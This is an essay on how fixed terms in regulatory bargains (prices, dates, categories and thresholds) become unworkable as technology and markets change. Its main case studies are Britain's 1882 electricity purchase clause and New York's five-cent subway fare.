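# How fixed regulatory bargains become unworkable as technology and markets change

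## What a regulatory bargain is and what fixes it in place

A regulatory bargain is a settlement in which a government gives private operators rights or protection and the operators accept duties in return. The usual example is an electricity company that agrees to serve every customer in a city at prices a regulator approves, while the government keeps rival suppliers out. *Deregulatory Takings and Breach of the Regulatory Contract* (Sidak and Spulber, 1996) describes the American version, in which the utility accepted a duty to serve in exchange for a protected franchise (an official right to operate in a territory) and a chance to earn a competitive return on its capital.

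Regulatory bargains often contain a price, a date or some other figure that seemed sensible when the bargain was made. The figure stays the same as costs, markets and technology change. The laws that California, New York and the European Union have written for advanced AI also depend on a number, the amount of computation used to train a system. It is unclear whether that number will remain workable for longer than the figures in older bargains did, and those bargains are the best evidence available.

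### Why operators want terms that are hard to change

Suppose a power station needs $10 million a year to repay its investors and $4 million a year to run. No company will build it without expecting at least $14 million in yearly revenue. Once it is built, the owner cannot move it or sell it for another use, so will keep running it for any revenue above $4 million. A regulator who wants to please customers can therefore cut prices until revenue barely covers the running costs, without causing the station to close.

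Economists call this the hold-up problem. The $10 million a year is at risk because it pays for sunk investment, meaning money spent on assets that the owner cannot move or resell if the terms worsen. Investors foresee this risk, so they will not build the city's power station without a promise they can believe.

A regulatory promise has to be hard to break if investors are to rely on it, but this also makes it hard to correct. *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited* (Crocker and Masten, 1996) reports Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller's comparison of telecommunications in several countries. Levy and Spiller found that private utilities kept investing only where rules restrained the regulator, the political system made those rules hard to change, and an institution could enforce both restraints. Where these protections were weak, a contract-like operating licence reassured investors better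 than a regulator's discretion did, but it was harder to adapt to new conditions.

The economist Victor Goldberg described the difficulty in a passage that Sidak and Spulber quote. A utility will be more willing to build a long-lived plant if customers grant it the exclusive right to serve them for twenty years. But customers would not want that plant if a better technology were likely to arrive within three years, and they have to decide whether to grant the right before they know if one will.

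Operators can exploit governments too. A company may bid low for a franchise and raise its prices later, when finding a replacement would be slow and expensive for the city.

### Why the contract is always incomplete

In 1968 the economist Harold Demsetz suggested that cities could do without utility regulators. A city would auction the franchise to the company that offered customers the lowest price, and competition for the contract would replace price control. Williamson (1976) replied in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*, which tried to distinguish services for which a market arrangement could work from those that would need some form of regulation. Goldberg (1976) replied in *Regulation and Administered Contracts*, which treated regulation as an implicit long-term contract that an agency administers on behalf of many customers. On this view, many of regulation's problems come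 from the service itself and would also arise under any private contract.

Crocker and Masten explain the reasoning behind both replies. A utility contract has to run for many years, because otherwise the two sides would renegotiate each time it lapsed, after the plant had already been built. Over that period costs and demand will change in ways that no drafter can list, and courts find elaborate conditional clauses hard to interpret. The contract therefore stays incomplete, with no rule for some future events and rules for others that suit different conditions. The parties can respond by agreeing on a procedure for setting later terms, which Goldberg likened to a constitution for the relationship. As they add price formulas, audits and dispute panels, the contract comes to look much like the regulatory commission that Demsetz hoped to avoid.

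Williamson's evidence came from Oakland, California. In 1970 the city invited bids for a cable television system and offered the franchise to the company with the lowest monthly fee for basic service. The 15-year contract provided for damages and termination, but disputes still arose over price, quality and timing, and the city was unable or unwilling to take over the system and hand it to another operator.

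A single city is weak evidence, and later research on cable was more favorable to auctions. Robin Prager found that winning bidders in 92 Massachusetts communities did not systematically break their promises, although more than a fifth of the 221 communities in her national survey reported major disputes, delays, poor quality or other problems. Mark Zupan concluded from data on 66 cable systems that operators sought to reopen terms mainly because of unforeseen circumstances, and that opportunism was infrequent. His result suggests that a bargain can stop working even when both sides behave honestly.

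In the nineteenth century, American cities granted gas, water and streetcar franchises for 20 or 30 years, sometimes 50, according to a history by George Priest that Crocker and Masten summarise. When problems appeared, cities first wrote more detailed contracts. When that failed, they wrote looser ones and left prices to council committees or arbitrators. Mahoney (2025), in *The Evolution of the Regulatory Contract*, presents the state utility commissions that followed as the next step in the same relationship, giving utilities more security of tenure and governments more chances to revisit prices.

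A revision clause is a provision for changing the terms later. It may index a price to a published measure or require a review every few years. A statute may instead give an agency power to change a number or definition in it (delegated updating), or set a date on which a provision lapses unless the legislature renews it (a sunset). Paul Joskow, whose work Sidak and Spulber cite, found that long-term contracts between coal mines and power companies had detailed price-escalation clauses, which fixed a method for adjusting the price rather than the price itself. Without a revision clause, the terms can change only through renegotiation, which here means any later change to them, whether by agreement, new law, court ruling, bankruptcy or public takeover.

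### What can be fixed, and where

A fixed term is a set price, date, category or number that the parties or the legislature write into the bargain and that does not adjust by itself. Oakland's monthly cable fee was a price, and the end of a 30-year gas franchise was a date. Congress fixed a category in 1978 when it created a class of small power producers called "qualifying facilities" and required utilities to buy their electricity at the cost the utility avoided by not generating the power itself or buying it from another source. Sidak and Spulber complain that utilities had to do so even when cheaper power was available. A generator's membership in the category could therefore matter more than the cost of its electricity.

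The fourth kind is a numerical threshold. The U.S. Supreme Court recounts an example at the start of *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). Federal regulators required savings and loan associations, banks that specialised in home mortgages, to hold capital equal to a set percentage of their assets as a cushion against losses. A threshold like this works only as long as the quantity it measures reflects the risk it was meant to limit.

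A fixed term can sit at several levels, and the level determines who can change it.

| Level | Who can change the term | What the change requires |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Those with power to amend it; courts can reinterpret it | In the United States, approval by three-quarters of the states |
| Statute | The legislature | A new law, usually with the executive's signature |
| Contract | The parties together; a legislature can sometimes override them | Consent, or a new law and possibly compensation |
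| Agency rule | The agency, within its statutory powers | A formal rulemaking |
| Voluntary pledge | Whoever made it | An announcement, or silence |

A veto point is a person or body whose consent a change requires. Within a decade, the savings and loan capital requirement was set at three levels with different veto points: rule, contract and statute. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, the industry's regulator, cut the requirement by rule from 5 to 4 percent in November 1980 and to 3 percent in January 1982. It also signed contracts with particular firms about what would count as capital. In 1989 Congress put a 3 percent minimum into a statute, and the statute's stricter definition of capital was what harmed firms.

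### Drift and lock-in

In *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge* (1837), U.S. Supreme Court Chief Justice Roger Taney described companies that state legislatures had chartered to build turnpikes and collect tolls on them. Some of the charters became worthless when railways opened along the same routes, although nobody had changed their text. This is drift, a change in what a rule does because circumstances have changed while its text has not.

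Lock-in occurs when a term of a bargain no longer works but those with authority to change it cannot or will not. Taney feared this would happen if judges read an unwritten right to exclude competitors into the turnpike charters. The old companies, "awakening from their sleep", would demand that courts stop the railways, and each could block its successor.

A regulatory bargain does not have to stay fixed as conditions change, but if officials can easily change its terms, they can also weaken them under pressure. High interest rates in the late 1970s left savings and loan associations paying depositors more than their old fixed-rate mortgages earned, and the Bank Board relaxed its capital rule twice in 14 months. The House Banking Committee later found that lower standards and accounting devices had hidden the industry's decline and let weak institutions keep operating.

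### When a bargain binds the state in law

The Charles River case began with a 1785 charter in which Massachusetts allowed a company to build a bridge between Charlestown and Boston and collect tolls for 40 years, after which the bridge would belong to the state. The company paid Harvard College £200 a year to replace the income from the college's ferry. In 1792 the legislature extended the term to 70 years. In 1828 it chartered the Warren Bridge, which would stand about 80 metres away on the Charlestown side and pass to the state within six years. By the time of the ruling the new bridge was free, so the old company's right to collect tolls was worth nothing, even though it was still intact.

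The company sued under the Contract Clause, the part of the US Constitution that forbids states to impair the obligation of contracts, and lost. Taney held that ambiguity in a public grant counts against the company, and that this charter contained no promise about other bridges. Justice Joseph Story's dissent was an early statement of the hold-up problem. He argued that nobody would risk capital on public works without some pledge that success would not bring on a rival, and added that Massachusetts had already found it necessary to grant an express exclusive privilege to get a railway built. Because Taney's rule interprets silence in the state's favour, it gives careful investors a reason to seek such protection in writing, for a stated term.

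Even written protection has limits. Under the reserved powers doctrine, a state cannot contract away certain powers, including the power to take property for public use if it pays compensation. Courts find that a state has given up other powers only if it did so in unmistakable terms. Later legislatures may also amend or repeal an ordinary statute.

*Winstar* tested these ideas against explicit agreements. In the early 1980s hundreds of savings and loan associations failed, and the federal fund that insured their deposits could not afford to close them all. The Bank Board persuaded healthier firms and outside investors to take over failing ones, largely by offering accounting concessions. A buyer could record the amount by which a failed institution's debts exceeded its assets as an asset called goodwill, count it towards the capital requirement and write it off over as long as 40 years.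 Glendale Federal took over a Florida association whose liabilities exceeded its assets by $734 million. Without the concession, the merger would have made Glendale immediately insolvent by about $460 million.

The 1989 statute excluded goodwill from core capital, apart from a temporary allowance. Regulators seized two of the three firms that later sued for damages, and the third, Glendale, survived by raising private money. The U.S. Supreme Court held the government liable. Congress had been free to change the law, and the firms did not ask for exemption from it, but the agencies had promised to bear the loss if the law changed. Justice David Souter borrowed a comparison from Oliver Wendell Holmes: someone who promises that it will rain tomorrow cannot make it rain, but takes the risk that it stays dry. Oyez, an archive of the Court's cases, records that seven of the nine justices agreed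 on the result, though Souter wrote for only a plurality.

This kind of legal lock-in is mostly financial, since the state may change the term if it pays. Souter conceded that having to pay could deter regulation that the public needs. Who gets paid depends on the wording of the contract. In a later dispute described in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, an appeals court found that the private parties had accepted the risk of regulatory change under the express terms of their alleged contract.

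### Why most lock-in is political

Sidak and Spulber extend the contract idea much further. They argue that a utility's franchise, the statutes and the commission's orders together form a contract, and that a state which opens the market to competitors owes the utility damages and may also owe compensation for taking its property. No single document contains this contract, but they write that asking to see it is like asking an Englishman for a copy of his constitution. That is a good reply as economics but a weaker one as law, because courts treat a statute as a contract only when its language and circumstances show that the legislature meant to create contractual rights. Most regulation is general law that makes no such promise, and Taney's rule against implied promises is still an obstacle to their claim.

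Political lock-in is therefore the more common kind. The legislature could lawfully change the term but does not, often because somebody profits from it. Sidak and Spulber describe regulators who let a utility overcharge businesses so that it can serve households or rural customers below cost. The arrangement survives only while the regulator keeps competitors out, so the incumbent and the favoured customers both have reason to defend it.

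Officials may prefer rigid terms as protection against political attack. In *Third-Party Opportunism and the Nature of Public Contracts*, Moszoro and Spiller argue that discretion in a public contract exposes officials to attack by political opponents, competitors and interest groups. They argue that officials write inflexible terms to protect themselves, and that the public bears the cost when conditions change. The argument is a theoretical model of government purchasing, so applying it to regulation is an extension.

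Such arrangements can last for decades and then end quickly. Mahoney argues that American controls on prices and entry in transport, communications and energy lasted partly because of how Congress worked. Until 1970, committee chairs owed their posts almost entirely to seniority, which let them exchange favours for years with the industries they oversaw. Reforms in the 1970s weakened the chairs, and many of the controls soon ended. Other scholars give more weight to economists' criticism of the controls, or to new technology that had made them less valuable to the industries. If Mahoney is right, Congress undermined the controls by accident, because its members had reorganised their committees for unrelated reasons.

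## Britain's Electric Lighting Act of 1882 and the 21-year purchase clause

By the late 1870s electric light was good enough to sell, but British companies needed permission to dig up the streets for their cables. In 1878 promoters brought 34 private bills to Parliament seeking this power, according to the Electricity Council's chronology *Electricity Supply in the United Kingdom* (1987). The Electric Lighting Act of 1882 set up a cheaper procedure. The Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for commerce, could grant a licence, which lasted up to seven years and needed the local authority's consent, or a provisional order, which Parliament had to confirm.

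Either document allowed a company to lay cables in a defined district and obliged it to supply people there. In return, the local authority could buy out the company after 21 years for the value of its plant, paying nothing for goodwill (the extra worth of an established business) or future profit.

### Where the clause came from

Ministers believed that earlier Parliaments had been too generous to gas and water companies. Lord Sudeley, who introduced the bill in the House of Lords, argued that those companies had shown how quickly a monopoly could grow, and that customers had suffered in price and quality. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that in the same speech he cited section 43 of the *Tramways Act 1870* as a precedent for the purchase clause. Under that section, a local authority could require a tram company to sell 21 years after the company received its powers,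 or at seven-year intervals after that. The authority would pay the current value of the track, buildings and equipment, with nothing for past or future profits or for the forced sale.

The electricity bill left the House of Commons with a purchase period of 15 years. Joseph Chamberlain, the President of the Board of Trade, had recommended that figure as a compromise when he expected companies to try out the light in a street or a few houses. Within months, promoters were planning installations that would cost hundreds of thousands of pounds. According to Hansard, Chamberlain told the Commons that 15 years would not always be long enough to justify such spending. Parliament settled on 21 years, or any shorter period written into a particular order. One Swansea MP thought even 15 years was too long. He argued that the science of electric lighting was less than 15 years old and that a monopoly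 would hold back improvements.

Lord Salisbury, who led the opposition in the Lords, objected that companies would bear all the losses from failure while municipalities collected the gains from success. Ministers answered that Parliament could soften the terms later if they proved too harsh. Salisbury replied that everyone knew how difficult it was to get any bill through. The Act had no provision for lengthening the 21-year period, so changing it would require a new statute.

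### What the clause did to an investment

A local authority had the right to buy but no duty to, so it could take over a business worth more than its equipment and leave a failing one with its owners.

Suppose a generating plant costs 100, lasts 40 years and earns 8 a year after running costs. Investors discount future income at 5 percent a year, so 8 received a year from now is worth about 7.6 today. The 40 years of income are then worth 137.3 today, 37.3 more than the plant costs.

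If the plant loses an equal amount of value each year and the local authority buys it at its depreciated value after 21 years, the owner receives 21 years of income, worth 102.6 today, and a payment of 47.5, worth 17.0 today. The owner's gain falls from 37.3 to 19.6. The authority pays 47.5 for another 19 years of income, worth 96.7 at the date of sale.

The first plant is still worth building, but the clause reduces the gain from later investment more. An identical plant added in year 15 has only six years before the sale and gains just 4.0. A company therefore had less reason to expand or modernise as the purchase date approached. The table shows the gain over cost, measured when the company builds the plant. Its last column uses the 42-year period that Parliament adopted in 1888.

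| When the company builds | No purchase right | Purchase in year 21 | Purchase in year 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 37.3 | 19.6 | 37.3 |
| In year 15 | 37.3 | 4.0 | 25.8 |

These figures assume a good price for used equipment. According to Hansard, the Earl of Crawford complained in the Lords that a machine lost half its value after three weeks of use. If the authority paid only half the depreciated value in year 21, the first plant would still gain 11.1, but the plant added in year 15 would lose 27.7. Investors knew in advance when the clause would expose them to the hold-up problem, but they could not be certain of the price they would receive.

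### Orders that nobody used

By July 1884 the Board of Trade had received 120 applications for provisional orders and granted 73. Chamberlain told the Commons that nobody had begun a supply under any of them, according to Hansard. In February 1888 a later President of the Board, Sir Michael Hicks-Beach, reported 74 orders, only one more than in 1884, and seven licences. Companies held 64 of these grants and local authorities 17. He knew of no case in which the holder was using the powers, according to Hansard.

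Some councils used their orders to keep others out. Brighton's council obtained one in 1883 but refused to act on it, while a private company supplied the town without official approval. The council also would not transfer its order to the company, according to *The False Start* (Kennedy and Delargy, 2025). When the Board of Trade threatened to revoke the order, the council set up a rival supply.

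In November 1884 a delegation of electrical companies asked Chamberlain for 42 years of secure tenure and a sale price based on the value of a working business. The law did not change until 1888. The government had too many bills of its own to sponsor another, so it agreed to support one from Lord Thurlow, who had banking connections. According to Hansard, Thurlow offered to drop his proposal to pay for goodwill, which had aroused opposition, but keep the extension to 42 years. Hansard also reports a Board of Trade minister telling the Lords that by April the Board had received a very large number of new applications from companies hoping for the longer period.

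The Electric Lighting Act of 1888 extended the purchase period from 21 years to 42, though orders could specify a shorter one. Kennedy and Delargy describe the new price as that of a going concern, although the Act still excluded goodwill. Hansard records an 1895 exchange about the Board of Trade's intention to make a company sell before it had operated for the full period.

### How much of Britain's lag the clause explains

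The United States had 235,000 arc lights in 1890, while British streets had only 700, according to *Explaining the Collapse of the British Electrical Supply Industry in the 1880s* (Shiman, 1993). Arc lights were very bright lamps suited to streets and large halls. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the British figure leaves out the many arc lights in factories and shops. But the United States also had almost 2,000 central stations, which each supplied many customers, in 1891, compared with 25 in Britain in 1889 by one count.

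In 1962 the historian Thomas Hughes blamed this lag on the purchase clause, and the timing of investment supports him. Supply companies launched after 1882 raised £60,000 from securities in 1886 and £561,000 in 1887, when investors expected Parliament to change the law. Kennedy and Delargy, who compiled these figures, write that many of the companies had been waiting for the amendment.

Losses on electrical shares gave investors another reason to stay away between 1882 and 1887. In 1882 the public put £2.2 million into 39 electrical ventures, about half of it into Anglo-American Brush and the firms that had bought rights to its arc lights. That August the directors of Anglo-American Brush paid out the money from selling those rights as a special dividend, with bonuses for themselves. In December they demanded more cash from shareholders to repay bank loans they had not disclosed, and the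 share price collapsed. By the end of 1885 all but one of the firms that had bought the rights had gone into liquidation, and their shareholders had recovered less than a tenth of their cash.

The crash came within months of the Act, so we cannot tell from the fall in investment after 1882 whether the crash or the Act did more harm. The crash may also have made the purchase clause matter less. If frightened investors demand a return of 8 percent instead of 5 percent, the plant in the example loses 4.6 even without a purchase right, and nobody builds it. The business historian Leslie Hannah has similarly argued that 21 years was too far away to trouble most investors.

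Kennedy and Delargy think fears of municipal purchase were misguided. They traced 17 companies that local authorities later bought and found an average annual return of 11.1 percent, weighted by the amount invested. Only one of the purchases was compulsory. Liverpool paid £405,000 in 1896 for a company with £250,000 of nominal capital, which gave shareholders a return of 9.3 percent a year. These returns are good evidence that municipal purchase could be profitable, but they are a weak test of the 1882 terms because most of the 17 companies were founded after the 1888 Act. Investors in 1883 also could not know that councils would later pay well.

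A company could also avoid the Act by running its wires over roofs instead of under streets. Liverpool's company began this way in 1883, and the engineer Robert Hammond helped to start supplies in Hastings, Eastbourne and Brighton without using the Act. Hammond could not raise new money after the crash and wound up his own firm in 1885, but his failure is hard to blame on the purchase clause. Overhead wires were poorly suited to a large central station, though, so the clause may have deterred bigger projects even though smaller ones avoided it.

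Cheap gas was another obstacle to electric lighting in Britain. By Shiman's figures, gas in the early 1880s cost about 79 cents per thousand cubic feet from London's largest supplier and $2.25 in New York. The economic historian Ian Byatt considered this difference the main reason Britain lagged. Shiman accepts that it mattered but doubts that it was enough to explain the lag. Only 21 cents of the gap came from more expensive American coal and labour, while 70 cents came from higher profits, so New York's gas companies could have cut prices sharply if electricity had threatened them. Cheaper coal and labour should also have lowered the cost of electricity in Britain.

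American cities bought electric light although it usually cost more than gas. By 1885 New York was paying more than three times as much for arc lights as gas would have cost in the same streets. British cities generally refused to pay such premiums. In London, the Chelsea authorities received an electric bid at double the price of gas. Many British councils also had a financial interest in gas, since municipal undertakings sold a third of the country's supply. The engineer F. Bailey, whose recollections the Electricity Council reprints, remembered two large municipal corporations sending their town clerks to oppose electric lighting concessions because the corporations had bought the local gasworks.

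The equipment was unreliable. Bailey helped to start a station near Paddington in 1885 whose engine produced 600 horsepower while supplying only four arc lamps. Even in 1888, he recalled, a satisfactory direct-current generator of 100 kilowatts was hard to find. At Godalming in Surrey, the Siemens company saw no prospect of getting the 400 to 500 private lights it needed to cover its costs, and ended the supply in 1884. But American companies were also working with immature machines, so poor equipment is a better explanation for the failure of early stations than for Britain falling behind.

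The purchase clause was probably one of several causes of the lag. It could deter companies from building large stations, which needed access to the streets and years of further investment, but it does not explain why small suppliers outside the Act also struggled. Kennedy and Delargy put more weight on the power the Act gave local authorities, which could obstruct a company without having to provide electricity themselves. That power lasted much longer than the 21-year term.

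### Districts too small for the new stations

The 1888 Act changed the purchase date but kept the system of local districts, which suited the technology of 1882. Edison's station at Holborn Viaduct in London supplied direct current at about 110 volts. At that voltage, cables to distant customers would have lost too much power or needed too much copper. Because the loss in a cable rises with the square of the current, raising the voltage tenfold cuts the current needed for the same power to a tenth and the loss in the same cable to a hundredth.

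Alternating current made it practical to supply electricity over long distances, because a transformer could raise the voltage for transmission and lower it again for the customer. According to Hansard, one peer told the Lords in March 1888 that an electrician who would have hesitated six years earlier to supply a place a mile away would now supply houses 30 miles away. One large station could now serve several towns and produce electricity more cheaply than a small station in each.

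According to the Electricity Council's chronology, the conditions attached to licences and orders prohibited suppliers from amalgamating. This was drift, since boundaries that had once suited a power station now kept stations too small. In 1889 a Board of Trade inquiry severely restricted the engineer Sebastian de Ferranti, who planned to supply a wide area of London with alternating current. Liverpool's supply stayed within the municipal boundary. Kennedy and Delargy treat Newcastle as the exception, because powerful families there had interests in both industry and local government and wanted cheap power across the region.

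The longer purchase period may have made the districts harder to change. A company with a full 42-year order from 1889 had secure tenure until 1931, and councils that had built or bought their own stations had investments to protect. In 1909 Parliament allowed suppliers to sell electricity in bulk and to cooperate across boundaries. A 1919 act created the Electricity Commissioners to organise larger districts, but gave them little power to compel existing suppliers to join.

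The First World War had made Britain's backwardness in electricity hard to ignore. In 1926, 38 years after changing the purchase date, Parliament passed the Electricity (Supply) Act, which left the districts in place but created a public body, the Central Electricity Board, to build a national high-voltage grid. The Board selected efficient stations, directed how much they generated and sold their output wholesale to local suppliers. These companies and councils still sold to the customers in their districts, but they no longer had to generate all their own power.

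## New York's five-cent subway fare, 1913 to 1948

New York City owned its first subway from the beginning and leased it to a private operator, the Interborough Rapid Transit Company, which supplied the trains and ran them. The line opened in October 1904 with a fare of five cents, the most the lease allowed. In March 1913 the city signed a new set of agreements, the Dual Contracts, with the Interborough and a Brooklyn company to build a much larger system. The contracts fixed the fare at five cents for 49 years.

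### What the city and the companies agreed

The city needed private money because the state constitution limited its debt to 10 percent of the assessed value of its real estate. In 1910 the Public Service Commission, the state agency responsible for the city's transit, invited private companies to build new lines with their own capital and received no bids. The commission's *Growth of the Dual System* describes about three years of talks with the Interborough. The company rejected the city's terms in 1911, then returned in 1912 after its Brooklyn rival offered to take the lines meant for the Interborough.

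According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Gilchrist v. Interborough Rapid Transit Company* (1929), the city spent $113 million building the new Interborough lines. The company contributed $58 million to construction and up to $62 million for equipment, all of which became the city's property. The Brooklyn company also paid for its equipment and part of its construction, and had borrowed $40 million in October 1912. In *Transit Unification History Tells of Long, Patient Fight*, Herbert Carpenter, who chaired a transport committee of the city's Merchants' Association, later estimated that the city had spent $380 million on both companies' new subways.

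The contracts pooled the revenue from each company's old and new lines, except the Interborough's elevated railways, and set the order in which claims on it would be paid. The table shows the main claims in the Interborough contract, based on the sums the company and the city eventually spent.

| Order | Who received the money | Yearly amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | City | Rent on the old subway, up to about $3 million |
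| 2 | Tax authorities, workers and suppliers | Taxes, running costs, maintenance and depreciation |
| 3 | Interborough | $6.3 million, its average profit from the old subway |
| 4 | Interborough | 6 percent on $80 million of new investment, or $4.8 million |
| 5 | City | 8.76 percent on its construction spending, or $9.9 million |
| 6 | City and Interborough equally | Anything left |

If costs rose, the city lost its return on its investment before the company lost its own. Any shortfall in the company's share carried over to later years, so when revenue recovered, the company collected what it was owed before the city received its return. The Brooklyn contract worked much the same way, with $3.5 million a year reserved for the company.

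The contracts had no clause for revising the fare, though they left some other terms open. According to the Public Service Commission's *Terms and Conditions of Dual System Contracts*, the parties set the depreciation rate for the first year only and agreed to settle later rates as they went. They also provided for arbitration. The city could take back the new Interborough lines after ten years of operation by paying up to 115 percent of what the company had spent, a more generous price than Britain's 1882 purchase clause offered.

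### What inflation did to the nickel

US consumer prices doubled between 1913 and 1920, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index, 1913-*. The fare clause had not changed, but by 1920 a nickel bought only about as much as 2.5 cents had when the parties signed. The table gives the nickel's value in later years and the fare that would have kept pace with prices.

| Year | Value of five cents in 1913 money | Fare needed to match the 1913 value |
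|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 5.0 cents | 5.0 cents |
| 1920 | 2.5 cents | 10.1 cents |
| 1928 | 2.9 cents | 8.7 cents |
| 1933 | 3.8 cents | 6.5 cents |
| 1940 | 3.5 cents | 7.1 cents |
| 1948 | 2.1 cents | 12.1 cents |

Passengers were also getting longer rides for their five cents. The longest possible trip on the Interborough's subway grew from 17.4 to 26.8 miles as the new lines opened. Building the lines and running the trains both cost far more than the parties had expected.

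In the year to June 1921, New York's transit companies took in $133 million but owed $150 million in running costs, taxes, rent and interest, according to findings by the Transit Commission, a new state agency, published in the Electric Railway Journal's *Radical Readjustment Proposed in New York City* (1921). The city was also $9.5 million short on interest and repayments for its subway debt, and taxpayers made up the difference. The Brooklyn company had already gone into receivership, in which a court appoints someone to manage an insolvent business.

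The Transit Commission argued that fares had in fact gone up. Streetcar companies, which also charged a nickel, had abolished free transfers and begun charging some passengers twice. Between 1918 and 1921 their average revenue per ride rose from 3.7 to 4.3 cents in Manhattan and the Bronx, and from 3.3 to 4.4 cents in Brooklyn. Subway passengers faced crowding and delays, and the taxes that covered the city's deficit added almost one cent to the cost of each ride.

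### Cities that raised their fares

Street railways across the country had similar problems. President Woodrow Wilson appointed the Federal Electric Railways Commission to investigate. The commission (1920) counted 62 companies in receivership at the end of May 1919 and another 56 by July 1920. It listed the uniform five-cent fare as one of 15 causes. The others included excessive debt and share issues from the industry's early years, taxes, unprofitable extensions, and the wartime rise in wages and material prices.

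By July 1920 more than 500 cities had allowed higher fares. Boston charged ten cents and Chicago eight. Many state commissions had granted temporary increases quickly, without waiting for a full valuation of each company's property. The Federal Electric Railways Commission heard little criticism of them, and found the most serious difficulties where a franchise fixed the fare and the state had no power to change it.

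Chicago had a bargain much like New York's, with a contract that set the fare at five cents and gave the city 55 percent of the net receipts. After a strike in the summer of 1919, the companies raised trainmen's pay from 48 to 65 cents an hour, and the state commission allowed a temporary fare of seven cents. Chicago argued that its contract prevented the increase, but Illinois judges held that the legislature had never given up its power over fares.

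These increases kept cars running, but the federal commission reported that new capital was still not flowing into the industry. A higher fixed fare could also have become outdated quickly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *One hundred years of price change* records a 23.7 percent rise in consumer prices in the year to June 1920, followed by a 15.8 percent fall over the next year. The commission had warned cities against committing to keep an emergency fare after conditions returned to normal.

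Its main recommendation, according to the newspaper article *Street Railways*, was to run every system at cost, with passengers paying enough to cover expenses and a fair return on the property. This required the public to trust a valuation of that property. Voters in Chicago, Denver and Minneapolis rejected such plans, largely because they distrusted the valuations.

### When a fixed fare bound the company

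Operators had once welcomed the fixed fare. Promoters believed a long franchise at five cents would always be profitable, and before the war it was often the cities that wanted to change the fare. In 1899 Detroit's council passed ordinances cutting fares on lines whose agreements allowed up to five cents. The street railway company sued, pointing out that it had pledged its right to those fares as security for $8.2 million in bonds.

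In *Detroit v. Detroit Citizens' Street Railway Company* (1902), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the city could not lower the fare without the company's consent. Michigan law had authorised cities and companies to set fares by agreement, so the agreements were binding contracts. The words "not more than five cents" capped the fare but did not give the council a right to demand a lower one. The ruling protected the company against the hold-up problem, because the council had tried to cut its revenue after the tracks were laid.

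San Antonio also fixed its streetcar fare by ordinance, but the Texas constitution kept all franchises under the legislature's control and prohibited irrevocable grants, so the city could not give the streetcar company a contract protecting it from a fare cut. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *San Antonio v. San Antonio Pub. Svc. Co.* (1921) that, without such a contract, the ordinance did not bind the company either once the fare had become confiscatory, meaning too low to provide a fair return on the company's property.

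New York's position was closer to Detroit's. In 1907 the legislature gave a state commission general power over unreasonable fares, but in 1912 it specifically authorised the contracts that the city and the companies were about to sign. The Transit Commission's lawyers later relied on the Detroit case and argued that the San Antonio ruling did not apply.

### Why New York's fare stayed at five cents

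The Interborough asked the state commission for a higher subway fare in 1920. The commission said it had no power to depart from the contract. The company challenged the decision in a state court but dropped the case before a final hearing. It applied again in 1922, received the same answer and did not appeal. In 1925 it asked the governor and legislature for help, but neither acted. Several public bodies could therefore block a higher fare, but the company also missed two chances to have a court decide whether the commission was right about the law.

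Politicians had good reason to defend the five-cent fare. A worker who took two rides a day, 300 days a year, would have paid $12 more each year at seven cents. The drawbacks of the low fare were harder for voters to see, because they were spread across tax bills, dirty stations and postponed repairs. According to The Metropole's *Political Broken Promises*, Mayor John Hylan said that a city-run subway would make enough profit at five cents to help pay for schools, parks and highways. When a lower court temporarily allowed a seven-cent fare in 1928, both Hylan and his successor, James Walker, promptly announced that they would run for mayor on a five-cent platform, as TIME reported, but neither offered a plan for better service at that price.

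The order of payments further weakened the case for a fare increase. Much of the extra revenue would have gone first to the company's guaranteed return and arrears, so a mayor who raised the fare could not have promised that the money would relieve taxpayers or improve the trains.

In 1921 the Transit Commission proposed replacing the companies' guaranteed returns and fixed fare with an automatic formula. The city would own every line, and surplus revenue would go into a "barometer fund" with a normal balance of, for example, $25 million. The fare would fall if the fund rose to $35 million and rise if it dropped to $15 million. The Electric Railway Journal reports that the commission wanted to remove all official discretion over the fare, though it would keep the fare at five cents for the first year.

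Tying the fare to the system's costs would probably have worked better than tying it to consumer prices. A fare indexed to prices would have been almost nine cents in the mid-1920s, when the Interborough was making a profit on its subways at five cents. But the proposal for a cost-based fare required the companies to surrender their rights and the city to give up control over a popular price. By Carpenter's account, little came of it for years.

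### The attempt to charge seven cents

On 1 February 1928 the Interborough filed new schedules that set a seven-cent fare on all its lines from 3 March. State law gave the Transit Commission 30 days to respond. At 9:20 a.m. on 14 February, the company asked a federal court to stop the commission and the city from enforcing the five-cent fare. Later that morning the commission rejected the schedules, again saying that it had no power to change the fare, and began proceedings against the company in state court.

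The Interborough argued that the five-cent fare had become confiscatory and that enforcing it would take the company's property without due process of law. It wanted an 8 percent return on the value of the whole subway, which it put at more than $600 million. But the city owned the tunnels, and the only subway property the Interborough still owned was older equipment that had cost at most $60 million and a small amount of real estate and office supplies.

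A three-judge federal court granted a temporary injunction in May 1928. The U.S. Supreme Court suspended the injunction and, in April 1929, reversed it, with three justices dissenting. The majority found that the company had not shown that the commission had acted improperly before the lawsuit, or that a five-cent fare was confiscatory on the subways, which the Court treated separately from the elevated lines.

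The Court did not decide whether the contract prevented the commission from raising the fare. It said the answer depended on complicated state statutes that no court had yet interpreted conclusively, and that New York's courts should interpret them first. It did reject the company's claim that New York law already clearly supported its position. Carpenter later wrote that the Court had ruled that only the city and the companies together could change the fare. The Court had not ruled this, though it was a fair description of how the contract worked in practice.

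### How much damage the fare did

The Interborough's subways made a surplus of $6.6 million in the year to June 1926, after interest and its existing rent to the city. Its elevated railways fell $4.1 million short of their costs that year and $4.9 million short the next. The company had leased most of the elevated lines in 1903 for 999 years and guaranteed their owner's shareholders a 7 percent dividend. TIME's *Tangled Transit* (1932) reports that the Interborough avoided receivership in 1922 by reducing that guarantee. Private investors accepted these worse terms while the fare stayed at five cents.

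A higher fare could still have covered the losses on the elevated lines, which carried 359 million passengers in 1927. Two more cents per passenger would have raised $7.2 million if ridership had held steady, and would have covered the $4.9 million shortfall even if about 9 percent of riders had left. The subway's profit also did not include a full return on the city's investment, so the fare could be adequate for the company while taxpayers lost money.

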